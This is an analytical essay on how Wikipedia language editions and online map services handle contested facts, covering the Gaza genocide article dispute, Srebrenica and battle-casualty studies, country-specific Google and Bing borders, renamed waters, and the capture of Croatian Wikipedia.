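In late 2025, two parts of the rule conflicted in one sentence of the English Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide." An editor had started the article in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza." After a long discussion in May 2024, editors shortened the title, and they later rejected four requests to change it again. These dates come from a draft article for The Signpost. Wales warned that the draft might mislead readers about his views, so his own statement on the talk page is a better source for them.

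By the autumn of 2025, the article's first sentence described the genocide as Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in the Gaza Strip", without attributing that description to anyone. Editors call this writing in Wikipedia's voice, which the policy reserves for facts that reliable sources do not seriously dispute.

On November 2, after an interviewer asked him about the article, Wales wrote on its talk page that it broke the neutrality rule. He argued that the claim that Israel was committing genocide was "highly contested," so Wikipedia could report it but not state it as fact. He proposed opening with a statement that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected the characterisation" of Israel's actions as genocide. He also wanted editors to keep the facts about conduct and casualties separate from the legal label.

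The editors who replied thought Wales was misreading due weight. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) quotes several of them. Hemiauchenia asked why the opinions of the UN and of human rights scholars should count the same as those of "obviously partisan" commentators and governments. Cortador pointed out that Wikipedia had never treated all voices as equal, and that if it did, its article on the Earth would present the planet's shape as a matter of debate. Wales answered that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the question, and that an editor's job was to document the debate without joining it.

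The editors had substantial sources for calling Israel's war a genocide. A UN inquiry had reached that conclusion in September 2025. Amnesty International had also reached it, and the International Association of Genocide Scholars, which has about 500 members, had passed a resolution to the same effect. But Israel's foreign ministry called the UN findings fake, some scholars and several governments rejected the charge, and the International Court of Justice had not yet ruled on it.

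The disagreement is about whose dissent makes a claim "seriously contested." If only reliable sources on the question itself count, a government's denial is good evidence of its position but much weaker evidence about genocide. On that reading, which fits Johnson and colleagues' distinction, the article should include Israel's denial and attribute it to Israel, but the denial does not by itself turn the scholars' finding into an opinion. That favors the editors, but Cortador's comparison to the shape of the Earth was too strong. A court was hearing a case about the genocide claim, and the word "intentional" in Wikipedia's voice treated the element of genocide that is hardest to prove as settled. The policy sets no threshold for how much agreement editors need before they can stop attributing a claim.

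Wales's alternative would tell readers that various bodies had taken various positions, but not which bodies or how many. The policy warns editors against this kind of vagueness. Encarta's final wording on the Armenian genocide was better because it named who held each position.

An administrator had locked the article on October 28 because of earlier disputes. Some outlets at first reported that Wales had locked it, and Al Jazeera corrected its story. Wales had given up the ability to ban editors in 2022 and his administrator's rights in 2023, so he no longer had the power to lock the article. A spokesperson for the Foundation described him as one of hundreds of thousands of editors. According to Pirate Wires, some other editors tried to have him barred from editing on the subject.

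In November 2026 the article still opened with the same description, though its introduction also included Israel's denial and mentioned that some academics and countries disputed the finding. Wikipedia's best-known founder could not change the sentence by declaring it wrong. The community's resistance to pressure from the top is impressive, but it doesn't show that the sentence was right, because the community could also reject a good correction.

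### Why editions divide by language

Wikipedia's editions are divided by language, unlike Encarta's national editions and Google's country versions, because the people who write an article together have to be able to read it. People in Delhi, Lagos and Chicago all edit the same English article on Kashmir. A link beside the article opens the Urdu edition.

When a language is widely spoken, editors from different countries have to argue over its Wikipedia articles. Supporters of the Argentine and British claims to the Falkland Islands readily meet on the English edition, but the Spanish edition has few editors with any attachment to the British claim. Where one country has most of a language's speakers, that language's edition comes close to being a national edition. The Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions are unusual because their readers can understand all three with little trouble, so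 the boundaries between them follow national identity more than comprehension.

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions. Johnson and colleagues counted 126 with a written neutrality policy, by checking which had a page corresponding to the English policy page. This method would miss an edition that had the same rule on another page, but the count suggests that many small editions have no such policy. Even editions with similar policies interpret and enforce them differently. Factions later took over a few editions, and the Wikimedia Foundation has been working on a common standard.

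Sources matter at least as much as rules. Editors mostly use books and newspapers they can read, and some languages have far more of these than others. Under the due weight rule, editors cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. If the French and German literatures on a battle disagree, editors working in French and German can both apply the rule honestly and write different articles.

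### Srebrenica in five editions

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys after taking the town of Srebrenica, which Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect. International courts have ruled that it was genocide. Rogers and Sendijarevic (2012), in *Neutral or National Point of View*, tested whether Wikipedia's language editions had come to agree about the massacre. They chose articles at least five years old, so editors had had time to reach a consensus, and compared their titles, tables of contents, details, references, images and talk pages. They also looked at the editors' names and locations.

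The researchers concluded that the articles expressed national points of view more than a neutral one. They traced the positions of the Bosnian, Dutch and Serbian articles to separate groups of editors who relied on different references. Editors from several of these editions also worked on the English article, which remained in dispute and which Serbian editors often called western. The Serbo-Croatian edition, which serves the same group of languages as the Bosnian and Serbian editions, tried to avoid nationalism and bring their accounts together.

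This is good evidence that time alone does not make editions agree, and the comparison of editors and references suggests why. But it concerns only one massacre, Srebrenica, in a region where the languages themselves are a political issue, and three of the countries involved had a direct stake in who was to blame. To estimate how often editions disagree in general, researchers need many events and a measure that does not depend on their own reading of the articles.

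### Do the editions converge?

Old battles are useful for comparing Wikipedia's language editions, because each side usually has its own language, historical tradition and count of the dead. *Converging “Truths”?*, a research paper still in progress in 2025, gives the example of the Battle of Aspern-Essling, which Napoleon fought against the Austrians in 1809. Until 2007, the French Wikipedia recorded a French victory and the German Wikipedia an Austrian one. The French article then changed to an Austrian victory without strategic consequences, and over the years the gap between the two editions' figures for French casualties shrank from 9,000 to 500.

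The researchers collected successive versions of articles on just over a hundred battles. Their numerical analysis used 14 languages and the infobox, the summary table at the top right of an article, which gives troop strengths and casualties. They measured disagreement by comparing how large an advantage each edition gave one side. For the Battle of Trafalgar, English accounts put 30,000 men on the French side against 17,000 on the English side, while French accounts have 26,000 against 18,500. The disagreement is

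|(30,000 − 17,000) − (26,000 − 18,500)| = |13,000 − 7,500| = 5,500.

They also compared the text. A multilingual language model turned each version of an article into a list of 1,024 numbers, which can be treated as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings give arrows that point in similar directions, whatever their language. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point the same way. The researchers measured each version's distance from the average of all the 2020 versions.

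They then compared the articles before and after an editor added an infobox or a link to another language's article. When both editions in a pair already gave casualty figures, those figures differed by an average of over 15,000 before the link. The gap fell to about 5,000 within three months and disappeared after a little over a year. The distance between the articles' texts fell by 10 to 12 percent after the links or infoboxes appeared. But disagreement over troop strengths first widened after a link and began to narrow only after five or six quarters.

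*Convergence of Truth Through Language Links in Historical Data*, Haag's thesis on a very similar subject, found no convergence. Haag took one version per year of articles on 40 battles in six languages and measured how far the infobox figures in the other five languages differed from those in English. The average difference ranged from 23 percent for Spanish to 33 percent for French. The German, Italian and Portuguese figures showed no statistically significant trend over the years, while the French and Spanish ones moved further from English by a little over one percentage point a year. Most numbers hardly ever changed. Haag therefore did not test the effect of language links.

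The two studies used almost the same method of extracting figures, with language models reading the infoboxes, so that is unlikely to explain the different results. Several other differences could:

- Timing. If editors fix the worst contradictions within a year of linking two articles, one version per year will record the change as a single step. Since articles got their links in different years, averaging by calendar year then blurs the steps.
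- Selection. The dramatic fall in casualty disagreement comes from pairs of editions that already had figures before the link. Haag's averages also include articles that began later or agreed from the start.
- Units. The first study counts soldiers, so a correction to one enormous battle can move the average a lot. Haag used percentages to avoid this.
- The yardstick. Haag measured everything against English. French and German figures could move toward each other without getting closer to the English ones.
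- Missing figures. Haag filled gaps with the value from an earlier version, which makes numbers look more stable than they were.

Haag's formula, as printed, also keeps plus and minus signs. If Haag applied it that way, a figure 20 percent above the English one would cancel one 20 percent below it, and the average would stay at zero even as both moved closer. The finding of divergence for French and Spanish is also weak because it rests on only eight trend lines per language, which are really four pairs of nearly identical upper and lower estimates. Haag also notes that the early years had few battles with figures, and that some early articles may have been straight translations, which would make the editions look closer at first than they really were.

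The evidence for convergence has problems too. Editors decide when to add a link or an infobox, and they may do it while already repairing an article, so the effects of the repair may be wrongly attributed to the link. Casualty disagreement was largest just before the link appeared, and unusually large gaps tend to shrink anyway. For infoboxes, only 62 article-language pairs had data from before the change, and only 43 of those had casualty figures. The text measure is also hard to interpret, because a short early draft will usually get closer to the 2020 average just by growing into a full article. The researchers plan to compare battles with uncontroversial subjects such as planets, which would help with some of these problems.

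Links and infoboxes probably prompt editors to correct some glaring contradictions fairly soon, but the remaining differences can last for years. Aspern-Essling fits this pattern quite well, since editors changed the victor in 2007 and the casualties in 2015, with long quiet periods in between. Nobody alive remembers most of the battles in the convergence study, though. Srebrenica is a harder case because survivors and perpetrators are still living and governments still care about the wording.

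Editions can also agree without being accurate. Articles in the winners' languages appeared about two years earlier than those in uninvolved languages, started out longer and were closer to the multilingual average. Some of this probably reflects the size of the English, French and German editions rather than victory. But if all editions gradually adopt the winner's casualty figures, measured disagreement falls even if those figures are wrong.

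### Slant and politically mixed teams

The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu studied political slant within the English Wikipedia by counting terms strongly associated with one political side in articles about American politics. According to Johnson and colleagues, they found that slant declined steadily over its first ten years, largely because new articles filled gaps in coverage. Greenstein and Zhu also compared Wikipedia with the expert-written *Britannica*. The differences came mainly from the greater length and range of Wikipedia's articles, not from their tone. Articles with more edits tended to be more moderate.

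This method can handle thousands of articles and doesn't rely on readers who may be partisan themselves. But about 60 percent of the Wikipedia articles on American politics contained none of the terms, so the method could not place them. It also measures only wording, so it would miss an article that used balanced vocabulary but left out the most important fact about a politician. And because neither encyclopedia is a neutral standard, the comparison shows how the two differ but not which is fairer.

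Articles may become more moderate because slanted ones attract people who disagree with them. Feng Shi and colleagues examined the makeup of editing teams and checked it against a survey sent to 500 editors, 118 of whom replied. They found that politically mixed groups argued more constructively on talk pages and produced better articles, on social and scientific subjects as well as politics. The survey also showed that the subjects people edited were only weakly related to their own politics, so it would be a mistake to infer editors' politics from the subjects they edit.

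With a response rate of 24 percent, the people who answered may not be representative. Mixed teams may also form around prominent articles, which would attract more careful work anyway. A high-quality article is also not necessarily neutral. Even so, the finding fits what Rogers and Sendijarevic found in the Srebrenica articles. Editors from the opposing sides worked on the English article, where the dispute never quite ended, while the Bosnian and Serbian articles each had editors with more in common.

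Few editors carry arguments from one language edition to another. In the convergence study's larger sample of battle articles, only 1,721 of the 56,000 editors, about 3 percent, had worked in more than one language, and three-quarters of those had edited in English. A mixed team is therefore much easier to assemble on the English Wikipedia than on an edition whose language only one side of a dispute speaks.

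### Views with few published sources

Critics object that due weight favors whoever has published more. A nation with universities, newspapers and a long tradition of military history will have more sources that count as reliable than one without them, so its view will get more space even if editors do nothing wrong. Johnson and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that Wikipedia can cover only what reliable sources have already documented, and that news organizations decide which events to cover as well as how to cover them. Editors can fix a poor selection of existing sources but can't make up for missing coverage.

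Haag's thesis offers modest evidence of how national sources get into the encyclopedia. It compared the first infobox figures for about 30 battles with figures in printed reference works in the same language. The median difference in casualties was zero for German, about 3 percent for French and about 4 percent for English. The average differences were much larger because the numbers for a few battles differed wildly. Many of the books gave no figures, and a match doesn't prove that an editor used that book. Still, close matches are what one would expect if each edition began with its own country's standard histories.

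Defenders of the rule can reply that the alternative is worse, because anonymous volunteers would have to decide directly who was right about Kashmir or Gaza, and the most persistent group would probably win. A stranger can at least check the number and quality of published sources. On the shape of the Earth, the balance of those sources also matches the evidence very well, because scientists publish freely on the subject and anyone can repeat their measurements.

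Wikipedia tracks the evidence less well for a recent killing in a place with no independent press. A survivor may know what happened in a village but be unable to add it to Wikipedia, because a personal memory is unpublished and can't be verified. A journalist or historian has to write it down first, and the government responsible may be able to stop them.

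## Online maps that draw borders differently for each country, 2005 to 2026

A Wikipedia article can give several paragraphs to a disputed border, but a map has room for only a line and a name. Google launched Google Maps in 2005 and soon ran into trouble similar to Microsoft's over Kashmir. Because Google kept its map on its own servers, it could show a different version in each country and redraw any version without recalling discs.

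### Google's rules for borders and names

According to its help page, Google Maps draws undisputed borders, such as the one between the United States and Canada, as solid gray lines. It uses dashed gray lines for disputed borders, and also for borders that a treaty has set but that are not legally final and borders that all the states involved use without a treaty. The countries involved may not be arguing about either of the last two kinds, so a reader who sees a dashed line can tell that the border is not final but not whether it is disputed.

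*MapWatch* (Soeller, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) mentions a text box in Google Earth, Google's digital globe, that once explained in 17 lines the status of Arunachal Pradesh, a region that India governs and China claims. Google Maps had no comparable explanation.

Where a country's law dictates how maps must show its borders, Google follows that law on the local version of its maps. In a statement from about 2020, reported by NDTV, Google said that its global site showed the claims of all the countries in a dispute, while local versions such as maps.google.co.in showed the local country's position, as its laws required. It said this "does not endorse or affirm the position taken by any side." A user in India therefore saw all of Kashmir as Indian, while users in Pakistan and most other countries saw a dotted outline.

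If two countries have different official names for a sea or lake they share, Google Maps shows users in each country the local name and users elsewhere both names, with one in parentheses. For American names, Google relies on the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), a federal database.

### How a user gets one map and not another

An online map is a grid of small square images called tiles. When someone opens Google Maps, the browser requests the tiles for the area and zoom level on screen, and Google sends the set for a particular country code, such as "de" for Germany. In 2010 Google said it had 32 versions of the world map. By 2015 software developers could request tiles for about 250 country codes, though most sets had the same borders.

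To choose which borders to show, a company can use the visitor's IP address, browser language or GPS signal. Soeller and colleagues could not establish exactly what Google used, but their collaborators in mainland China whose internet provider was in Hong Kong reported seeing the Hong Kong version. Two neighbors in mainland China could therefore see different borders for their own country if they had different providers. Google offered ordinary users no setting for choosing a version. Microsoft's Bing Maps did, but users had to know to look for it.

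### MapWatch

By 2014 journalists and bloggers had noticed several borders that changed with the viewer's country, but they had examined only one dispute at a time. Soeller and colleagues wanted to check the whole world repeatedly. They wrote a program, MapWatch, that downloaded every tile of Google Maps and Bing Maps as served to each of 250 countries and territories, at a scale of about 87 kilometers to the centimeter, which is detailed enough to show national borders. One pass took six days for Google's 156,060 tiles and two and a half days for Bing's 65,280.

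The program made its first full pass in January 2015. For each tile, it computed a hash, a short code that changes if the image changes at all. Comparing the hashes for the same place across countries revealed 24 regions on Google and 12 on Bing where users saw different tiles. The researchers then examined these regions by eye and found that 15 of the differences on Google and nine on Bing involved borders. Most of the rest involved names of cities or provinces. The 24 border differences came from six disputes.

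Tracking changes was harder. By September, Google had updated 8,283 tiles and Bing 612, mostly to adjust details such as small lakes, forests and the exact position of a city. The researchers tried to filter out these updates automatically, but nearly every updated tile had many altered pixels, and text-recognition software could not reliably read labels against a colored map.

So the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid 85 cents for each batch of eleven animations. Each animation switched between the old and new versions of a map tile, and the worker answered whether a border had changed. One of the eleven was a test with a known border change, and the researchers rejected the whole batch if the worker missed it. Three workers saw each of the other animations, and the researchers checked the tile if at least one worker reported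 a change.

The workers flagged 425 of 4,914 pairs, and the researchers had to check only those. Of the flagged pairs, 127 contained a border change and the rest were false alarms. This cost about $298 a month and took an hour and a half of the researchers' time.

The paper puts the workers' accuracy at about 98 percent, based on a random sample of 200 pairs, of which workers judged 195 correctly. This sample doesn't measure how well workers spotted real changes, because none of the 200 pairs contained a border change. All five errors were false alarms, and a worker who always answered "no" would have scored 100 percent. The test pairs are better evidence that workers noticed real changes, since the researchers accepted 1,533 of the 1,638 batches.

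Together, the first pass and the later monitoring found seven disputes in which at least one service varied the border.

| Dispute | Service | Users with a different map | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arunachal Pradesh and the rest of the China-India border | Google and Bing | China, India | Their own country's claim |
| Kashmir | Google and Bing | China, India | Their own country's claim |
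| Crimea | Google | Russia, Ukraine | A solid border with Ukraine in Russia, no border in Ukraine, a dashed one elsewhere |
| South China Sea | Google | China | A line of ten dashes around the sea, marking it as Chinese |
| Western Sahara | Bing | Morocco | No border between Morocco and Western Sahara |
| Antarctica | Bing | Argentina | Lines marking Argentina's claim |
| South Ossetia | Google | Russia, Ukraine, Ascension Island | A border around the region, inside Georgia |

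Google Maps added a border around South Ossetia during the study. South Ossetia is a breakaway part of Georgia that Russia backed in a five-day war in 2008. It signed a treaty of "alliance and integration" with Russia in March 2015, and the workers spotted the new border in May.

Ascension Island is the odd entry because it is a South Atlantic island with fewer than 1,000 residents and no stake in the Caucasus. Yet 62 percent of the border updates the study found on Google appeared there first. The researchers suspect that Google tested changes on the Ascension version, perhaps because the island's code, "ac," comes first alphabetically. They could not tell whether Google ever showed that version to anyone on the island.

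Throughout the study, MapWatch recorded the tiles that Google and Microsoft supplied for a country code, which may not always be what people in that country saw. The scale also hid borders shorter than about 50 kilometers, so there may have been more than seven cases. But the differences were easy to see for the large disputes. Measured in pixels, China was about 21 percent bigger on the Google map for mainland China than on the one for everyone else, mostly because of the South China Sea.

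### Arunachal Pradesh and Crimea

Google seems to have arrived at three maps of Arunachal Pradesh after two embarrassments, which Miranda Bogen, a policy analyst at the nonprofit Upturn, described on the American radio program On the Media. In 2007 the color of a border in Google Earth implied that China governed the region and India claimed it, when the reverse is true. After an Indian publication pointed this out, Google replied that it followed international standards, but the old border was back a week later. In 2009 a faulty update showed Indian users place names in Chinese characters while the two governments were preparing for border talks. Google then settled on one map for India, one for China and a third for everyone else that marked the dispute.

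Google did the same for Crimea within weeks of the annexation in 2014. According to NPR, a Google Russia spokeswoman told the news agency Itar-Tass that the company followed local law on borders. Other publishers chose one map for all readers. Rand McNally, an American mapmaker, followed the US State Department and kept Crimea in Ukraine, while National Geographic shaded it differently from both Ukraine and Russia.

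Two years later Google changed some place names in Crimea, and the Russian government accused it of "topographical cretinism." Bogen said that Russia threatened Google's business in the country and that Google restored the old names a few days later. Making separate maps for different countries had not kept Google out of the dispute, because it still had to choose the names on each map.

Apple was slower to comply. It first proposed showing Crimea as undefined territory, but in November 2019 Russia's lower house of parliament announced that Apple's Maps and Weather apps now showed the peninsula as Russian to users in Russia. After Ukraine protested, Apple said it had followed Russian law and would review how it handled disputed borders. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, people outside Russia noticed that Apple Maps was showing them Crimea as part of Ukraine.

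### Costa Rica and Nicaragua, 2010

In late 2010, Nicaraguan troops under Edén Potential crossed into an area near the San Juan River that Costa Rica considered its own, took down a Costa Rican flag and raised theirs. Pastora told the press that Google Maps showed he was right. Google had drawn the border incorrectly, and headlines called the incident the first Google Maps war.

In Bogen's account, the map mattered much less. The troops entered the area before anyone consulted Google Maps, so the map was "a convenient foil." Costa Rica complained to Google, which checked with the State Department, the source of some of its data. Google then corrected the line, even though Nicaragua asked it not to. In 2015 the International Court of Justice ruled that the area belonged to Costa Rica.

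Google did well in one respect here by correcting an error against a government's wishes. But Nicaragua is a small market, and the State Department's data supported the correction, so the case is not a good guide to what Google would do if India or China made the request.

### Do separate maps harden disputes?

Soeller and colleagues argue that showing people different borders without telling them may worsen nationalist disputes, because each side comes to see its own version as the truth. Bogen makes the same argument, as does the legal scholar Ethan Merel in a law-journal article that Popular Science summarizes in *Google Maps Moves The World’s Borders Depending On Who’s Looking*.

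The argument is plausible, but none of them tested it. MapWatch collected map tiles but did not survey people in India or Russia about what they believed about a border, or whether a map had changed their mind. Merel's example of a dispute arising from Google Maps, between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, doesn't fit well because Google's map contained an error, apparently the same one for both countries, and the soldiers moved before the map became an issue.

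However, separate maps probably prevent some controversies in the short run. The 2009 controversy over Arunachal Pradesh started when the separation failed and Indian users saw Chinese names. People in India and Pakistan had also grown up with incompatible borders long before Google Maps, because for decades each country's printed maps had shown the whole of Kashmir as its own.

Showing each country different borders could still do gradual harm that nobody has measured. Readers of an Indian government map know who drew it, but Google Maps has the same name and design in Delhi and Beijing, so users can easily assume that everyone sees the same borders.

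Google's claim that it endorses no side is fair for the global map, which marks disputed borders with dashed lines, but much weaker for the local maps. Google can obey a law without agreeing with it, but an Indian user sees a solid line with no sign that Indian law required it. A Google executive said in 2010 that the company provided as much information as possible "so that users can make their own judgments." But users in India and China, who would have the most use for a note about the dispute, don't get one.

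Law also does not explain every case. Google still drew the ten-dash line for Chinese users, although it had withdrawn its search engine from China in 2010 and China had effectively banned its services. Microsoft did not draw the line for them, although it had a large business in China. Five of the seven disputes in the study involved China, India or Russia, all big markets, so commercial pressure could explain the pattern as well as legal pressure could. The researchers could not separate the two because neither company disclosed which governments had asked for changes.

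Soeller and colleagues ask companies to tell users when a map has been adapted for their country and to let them switch to another version. Their case holds even if the maps don't harden anyone's opinions, because people can't correct for a difference they don't know about.

### OpenStreetMap and the ground rule

OpenStreetMap is a free map that volunteers have built since 2004, much as others write Wikipedia. It keeps one shared database for the whole world. For disputed territory, its rule is to map what is true on the ground, which generally means drawing the border where one side's actual control ends. Volunteers can check that by going there or looking at who runs the police and issues the license plates, without having to decide who has the better legal claim.

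Under the rule, every user sees the same border, and it is hard for a government to change that border by passing a law. But the rule considers only who controls a territory, so an army can change the map by seizing land. Crimea should therefore have moved to Russia in 2014. Instead, the volunteers who handle disputes temporarily placed the peninsula inside both countries' borders. In November 2018 they decided to apply the rule and leave it only in Russia. Ukrainian contributors objected, and in December the board of the OpenStreetMap Foundation, which supports the project, restored the double border.

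Supporters of the November decision had a reasonable argument, since Russia had controlled Crimea for more than four years and making an exception to the rule for the most controversial case would encourage every other country to ask for one. The Ukrainian side could answer that most readers take a border on a map to mean lawful possession, regardless of the project's stated policy. Each side was right about a different point, and the double border was an awkward way to show both control and legal title.

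Companies that use OpenStreetMap's data can still draw their own borders on top of it, so their users may not all see the single set of borders in the database.

### The Gulf of Mexico

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America." Google said it would do the same once GNIS had changed, citing its "long-standing practice" of copying name changes from official sources, as Canti (2025), in *Google Maps cambiará el nombre del golfo de México*, reported. By mid-February, Google Maps had three labels:

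- In the United States: Gulf of America
- In Mexico: Gulf of Mexico
- Elsewhere: Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)

Mexicans therefore still saw "Gulf of Mexico", but their government objected to what Google showed users elsewhere. Mexico argued that Trump could not rename the whole gulf because the United States has jurisdiction over only about 46 percent of it, compared with 49 percent for Mexico and 5 percent for Cuba, according to Associated Press' *Mexico says it owns more of the ‘Gulf of America’* (2025). Cris Turner, a Google vice president, replied that international treaties were not meant to regulate private mapmakers and that Google was applying its policies "impartially and consistently across all regions."

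The MapWatch study gives some reason to doubt that Google has applied its policy consistently. It found that in 2015, users in thirteen mostly Arab countries saw "Arabian Gulf" on Google Maps, while the rest of the world saw only "Persian Gulf." Under the rule that Google later applied to Mexico, people elsewhere should have seen both names. Google may have changed its practice over the next ten years, or shown the second name only at a closer zoom, but either would make the policy less settled than Turner's letter suggests.

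In May 2025, President Claudia Sheinbaum announced that Mexico had sued Google over the name "Gulf of America" and said there had already been a "first resolution" (Connor, 2025, *Mexico sues Google over Trump's renaming of Gulf of Mexico*). Mexico wanted Google to show all users "Gulf of America" only over the American part of the water and "Gulf of Mexico" over the Mexican and Cuban parts. No final ruling seems to have been made public since.

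Copying an official database spares Google's staff from judging each name on its merits. But it protects against political pressure only if the database is independent, and GNIS followed a presidential order. Officials were also monitoring private companies. On the morning of February 10, 2025, an Interior Department official asked the acting head of the US Geological Survey to list, by the end of the day, the government and private maps that had adopted the new name. Levinthal (2025), in *Inside the Frantic Push to Change Online Maps*, found the request among emails about getting Apple and other mapmakers to change.

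### Lake Ontario, and a proposal for the Atlantic

The same thing happened in August 2026 to Lake Ontario, which the United States shares with Canada. Two days after Trump signed an order renaming it "Lake America," Google began using that name for American users. Canadians still saw "Lake Ontario," and people outside North America saw both names, according to Desai and Wilson's *Google maps changes Lake Ontario to ‘Lake America’ for U.S. users* (2026).

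Canadians could still see the American name outside Google Maps itself, on websites that embed a Google map. Global News' *Why some Canadian website maps show ‘Lake America’ instead of Lake Ontario* reported that the name had appeared on the sites of Elections Canada and Hydro One, an electricity company. A Canadian looking up a polling station on the Elections Canada site could thus see the name that the US president had chosen. The likely cause is that a developer who embeds a map can specify a country code, and a site that doesn't specify one may get the American version.

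*‘Now they kiss my ass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple made the same change for American users in September, but that MapQuest, an older American map service, refused. So American law apparently left mapmakers a choice, and Google and Apple were following their own policies or avoiding a quarrel with the president.

Trump told a rally in October 2026 that he had called Google about the Gulf, and that the company would not have taken his call in his first term. His statement is the only evidence of the call, and Google's naming rule would have produced the same label without it. *Trump wanted a ‘Trump Ocean’ on Google Maps* (Lin, 2026) reports that he also said Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had turned down a request to rename the Atlantic the "Trump Ocean." If that is true, Google does refuse some requests to rename places. But under its naming rule, as the company has described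 it, Google would seem to have to show American users the new name if GNIS ever adopted it.

### Western Sahara and the UN's two lines

In November 2025, just after the UN Security Council backed Morocco's plan for Western Sahara, reports spread in Morocco that Google had erased the dashed line between the country and the territory. Western Sahara is a former Spanish colony that Morocco mostly controls and an independence movement also claims. Google told the news agency AFP that it had changed nothing, and that people in Morocco did not see Western Sahara marked on the map, while people elsewhere saw the name and a dotted border.

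Google described the two versions of its map unusually clearly, but only after a rumor had spread. Its description also suggests an earlier change that went unnoticed, because in 2015 Soeller and colleagues found that Bing left out the line for Moroccan users but listed no such difference on Google.

Merel proposed that the United Nations settle conflicts between maps. Google replied that UN publications were not detailed enough and often took no position on names. When South Sudan became independent in 2011, the UN admitted it within days, but the declaration of independence came with no border data, so Google worked out the borders with the World Bank, some UN bodies and local residents.

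The UN's own maps can also cause offense. On July 1, 2026, it published a world map that drew separate Indian and Chinese claim lines around Arunachal Pradesh and Aksai Chin, an area that China governs and India claims. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Map Sparks Row Over Arunachal, Aksai Chin Claim Lines* (2026) described the controversy in India that September. The map labeled Arunachal Pradesh's southern boundary with the Indian state of Assam a "Chinese Line" and left out its boundary with Nagaland, another Indian state.

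The UN map shows and labels both claims, which gives readers more information than Google's dashed line does, and everyone sees the same version. But to many Indians, the "Chinese Line" gave legitimacy to a claim that their own maps never show. The dispute came days after India voted for a UN resolution called "Correct the Map," which promotes a projection that shows the continents at their true relative sizes.

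## Language editions captured, blocked or copied, 2009 to 2026

A government that wants Google Maps to show a different border can take its request to one company. On Wikipedia, volunteers decide the wording of each article, so changing it against their wishes takes more effort. A faction can outnumber the other editors or drive them away, while a government can block access to the site, take it to court, or publish its own altered copy.

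### How a small group takes over an edition

Each language edition of Wikipedia elects its own administrators, who can block accounts, delete pages and lock articles. An election on the English edition often draws a couple of hundred voters, but on a small edition a dozen friends voting together can decide the result, particularly if some of them use more than one account.

Once the group holds a few of these posts, it can start blocking its opponents without citing their opinions. People who keep losing arguments tend to get angry, and an administrator can then block them for incivility. Blocked editors cannot argue on talk pages or vote in the next election, and others leave when they see disputes end this way.

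The group can then control which sources count as reliable. The due weight rule depends on that judgment, and the editors of each edition make it for themselves. If the remaining editors accept a nationalist magazine and reject academic historians, they can follow the rule faithfully and still write a nationalist encyclopedia.

### Croatian Wikipedia

The best-documented case is Croatian Wikipedia, which volunteers started in 2003. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that one group had in effect controlled it from 2011 to 2020. The Foundation described the members as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies." They reverted and banned editors who disagreed, and filled articles with the Croatian far right's account of history. The article on Jasenovac, for example,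 called it a collection and labor camp, although the Ustasha regime murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and others there during the Second World War.

The edition was small enough for this to work. By one count, it had 312,153 registered users, but only 490 had been active in the previous 30 days, and it had 13 administrators.

The problem was easy to detect. Croatian editors complained for years, and in 2013 critics collected examples on a Facebook page. Newspapers covered the story and the education minister advised students not to use the Croatian edition, but the group kept control for another seven years.

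The capture of the Croatian edition lasted mainly because nobody outside it had both the power and the will to intervene. The Wikimedia Foundation left editorial matters to volunteers. Editors who had lost disputes on the edition could open a "request for comment" on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers discuss matters affecting several projects. But this could only start a discussion, and most potential participants could not read the articles. The Foundation's 2021 evaluation, which The Signpost quoted at length, called this process an "evident failure" and found no adequate alternative.

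The evaluation also partly blamed the existence of separate editions for such closely related languages. An editor tired of the Croatian administrators could move to the Serbo-Croatian edition and still be understood, which left fewer opponents behind. That is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the Serbian edition was in the same position. It was about as old and as large, and faced similar pressure from people with similar aims, yet no group took it over in the same way. How each community had organized itself seems to have made the difference.

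The group lost control in 2020. That November, volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects voted to ban one of the group's leading administrators from every project, and the Croatian edition's community removed others from their posts. The Foundation's evaluation, which explained the takeover, appeared in June 2021, after the group had lost control.

### The Holocaust in Poland on the English Wikipedia

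The English Wikipedia is far too big for a small group to control, but many of its articles have only a few regular editors. In 2009 its Arbitration Committee sanctioned members of a private mailing list who had coordinated their edits and votes on Eastern European subjects.

In February 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued that something similar had gone on for years in articles about the Holocaust in Poland. For *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, they examined 25 articles and nearly 300 talk pages, noticeboards and arbitration pages, and interviewed editors. They concluded that a group of committed editors had played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews, and inflated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. In their account, the group prevailed by persisting and by defending weak sources against academic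 ones.

For about fifteen years, until 2019, the English Wikipedia wrongly stated that the Germans had run an extermination camp in Warsaw and gassed some 200,000 Poles there. The Germans did have a concentration camp in the city, but historians have found no evidence of mass gassing in it.

Editors whom Grabowski and Klein criticized replied that the essay contained factual errors, ignored edits that did not fit its argument, presented ordinary disagreements over sources as a campaign, and exposed volunteers to harassment. Some of these objections are reasonable. The two historians chose their 25 articles because they saw problems in them, so the essay can't show how common such distortion is. Grabowski was also not a detached observer, since editors had argued over whether to cite his books. But ordinary disagreement doesn't easily explain a false death toll that stood for fifteen years.

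The Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative in March 2023 and decided it in May. It banned three editors from the subject, including people on both sides. It also strengthened a restriction on sources, so that if someone removes a non-scholarly source from one of these articles, nobody may put it back without first getting agreement on the talk page. Klein thought the decision was far too weak because the arbitrators ruled on the editors' conduct but not on the history.

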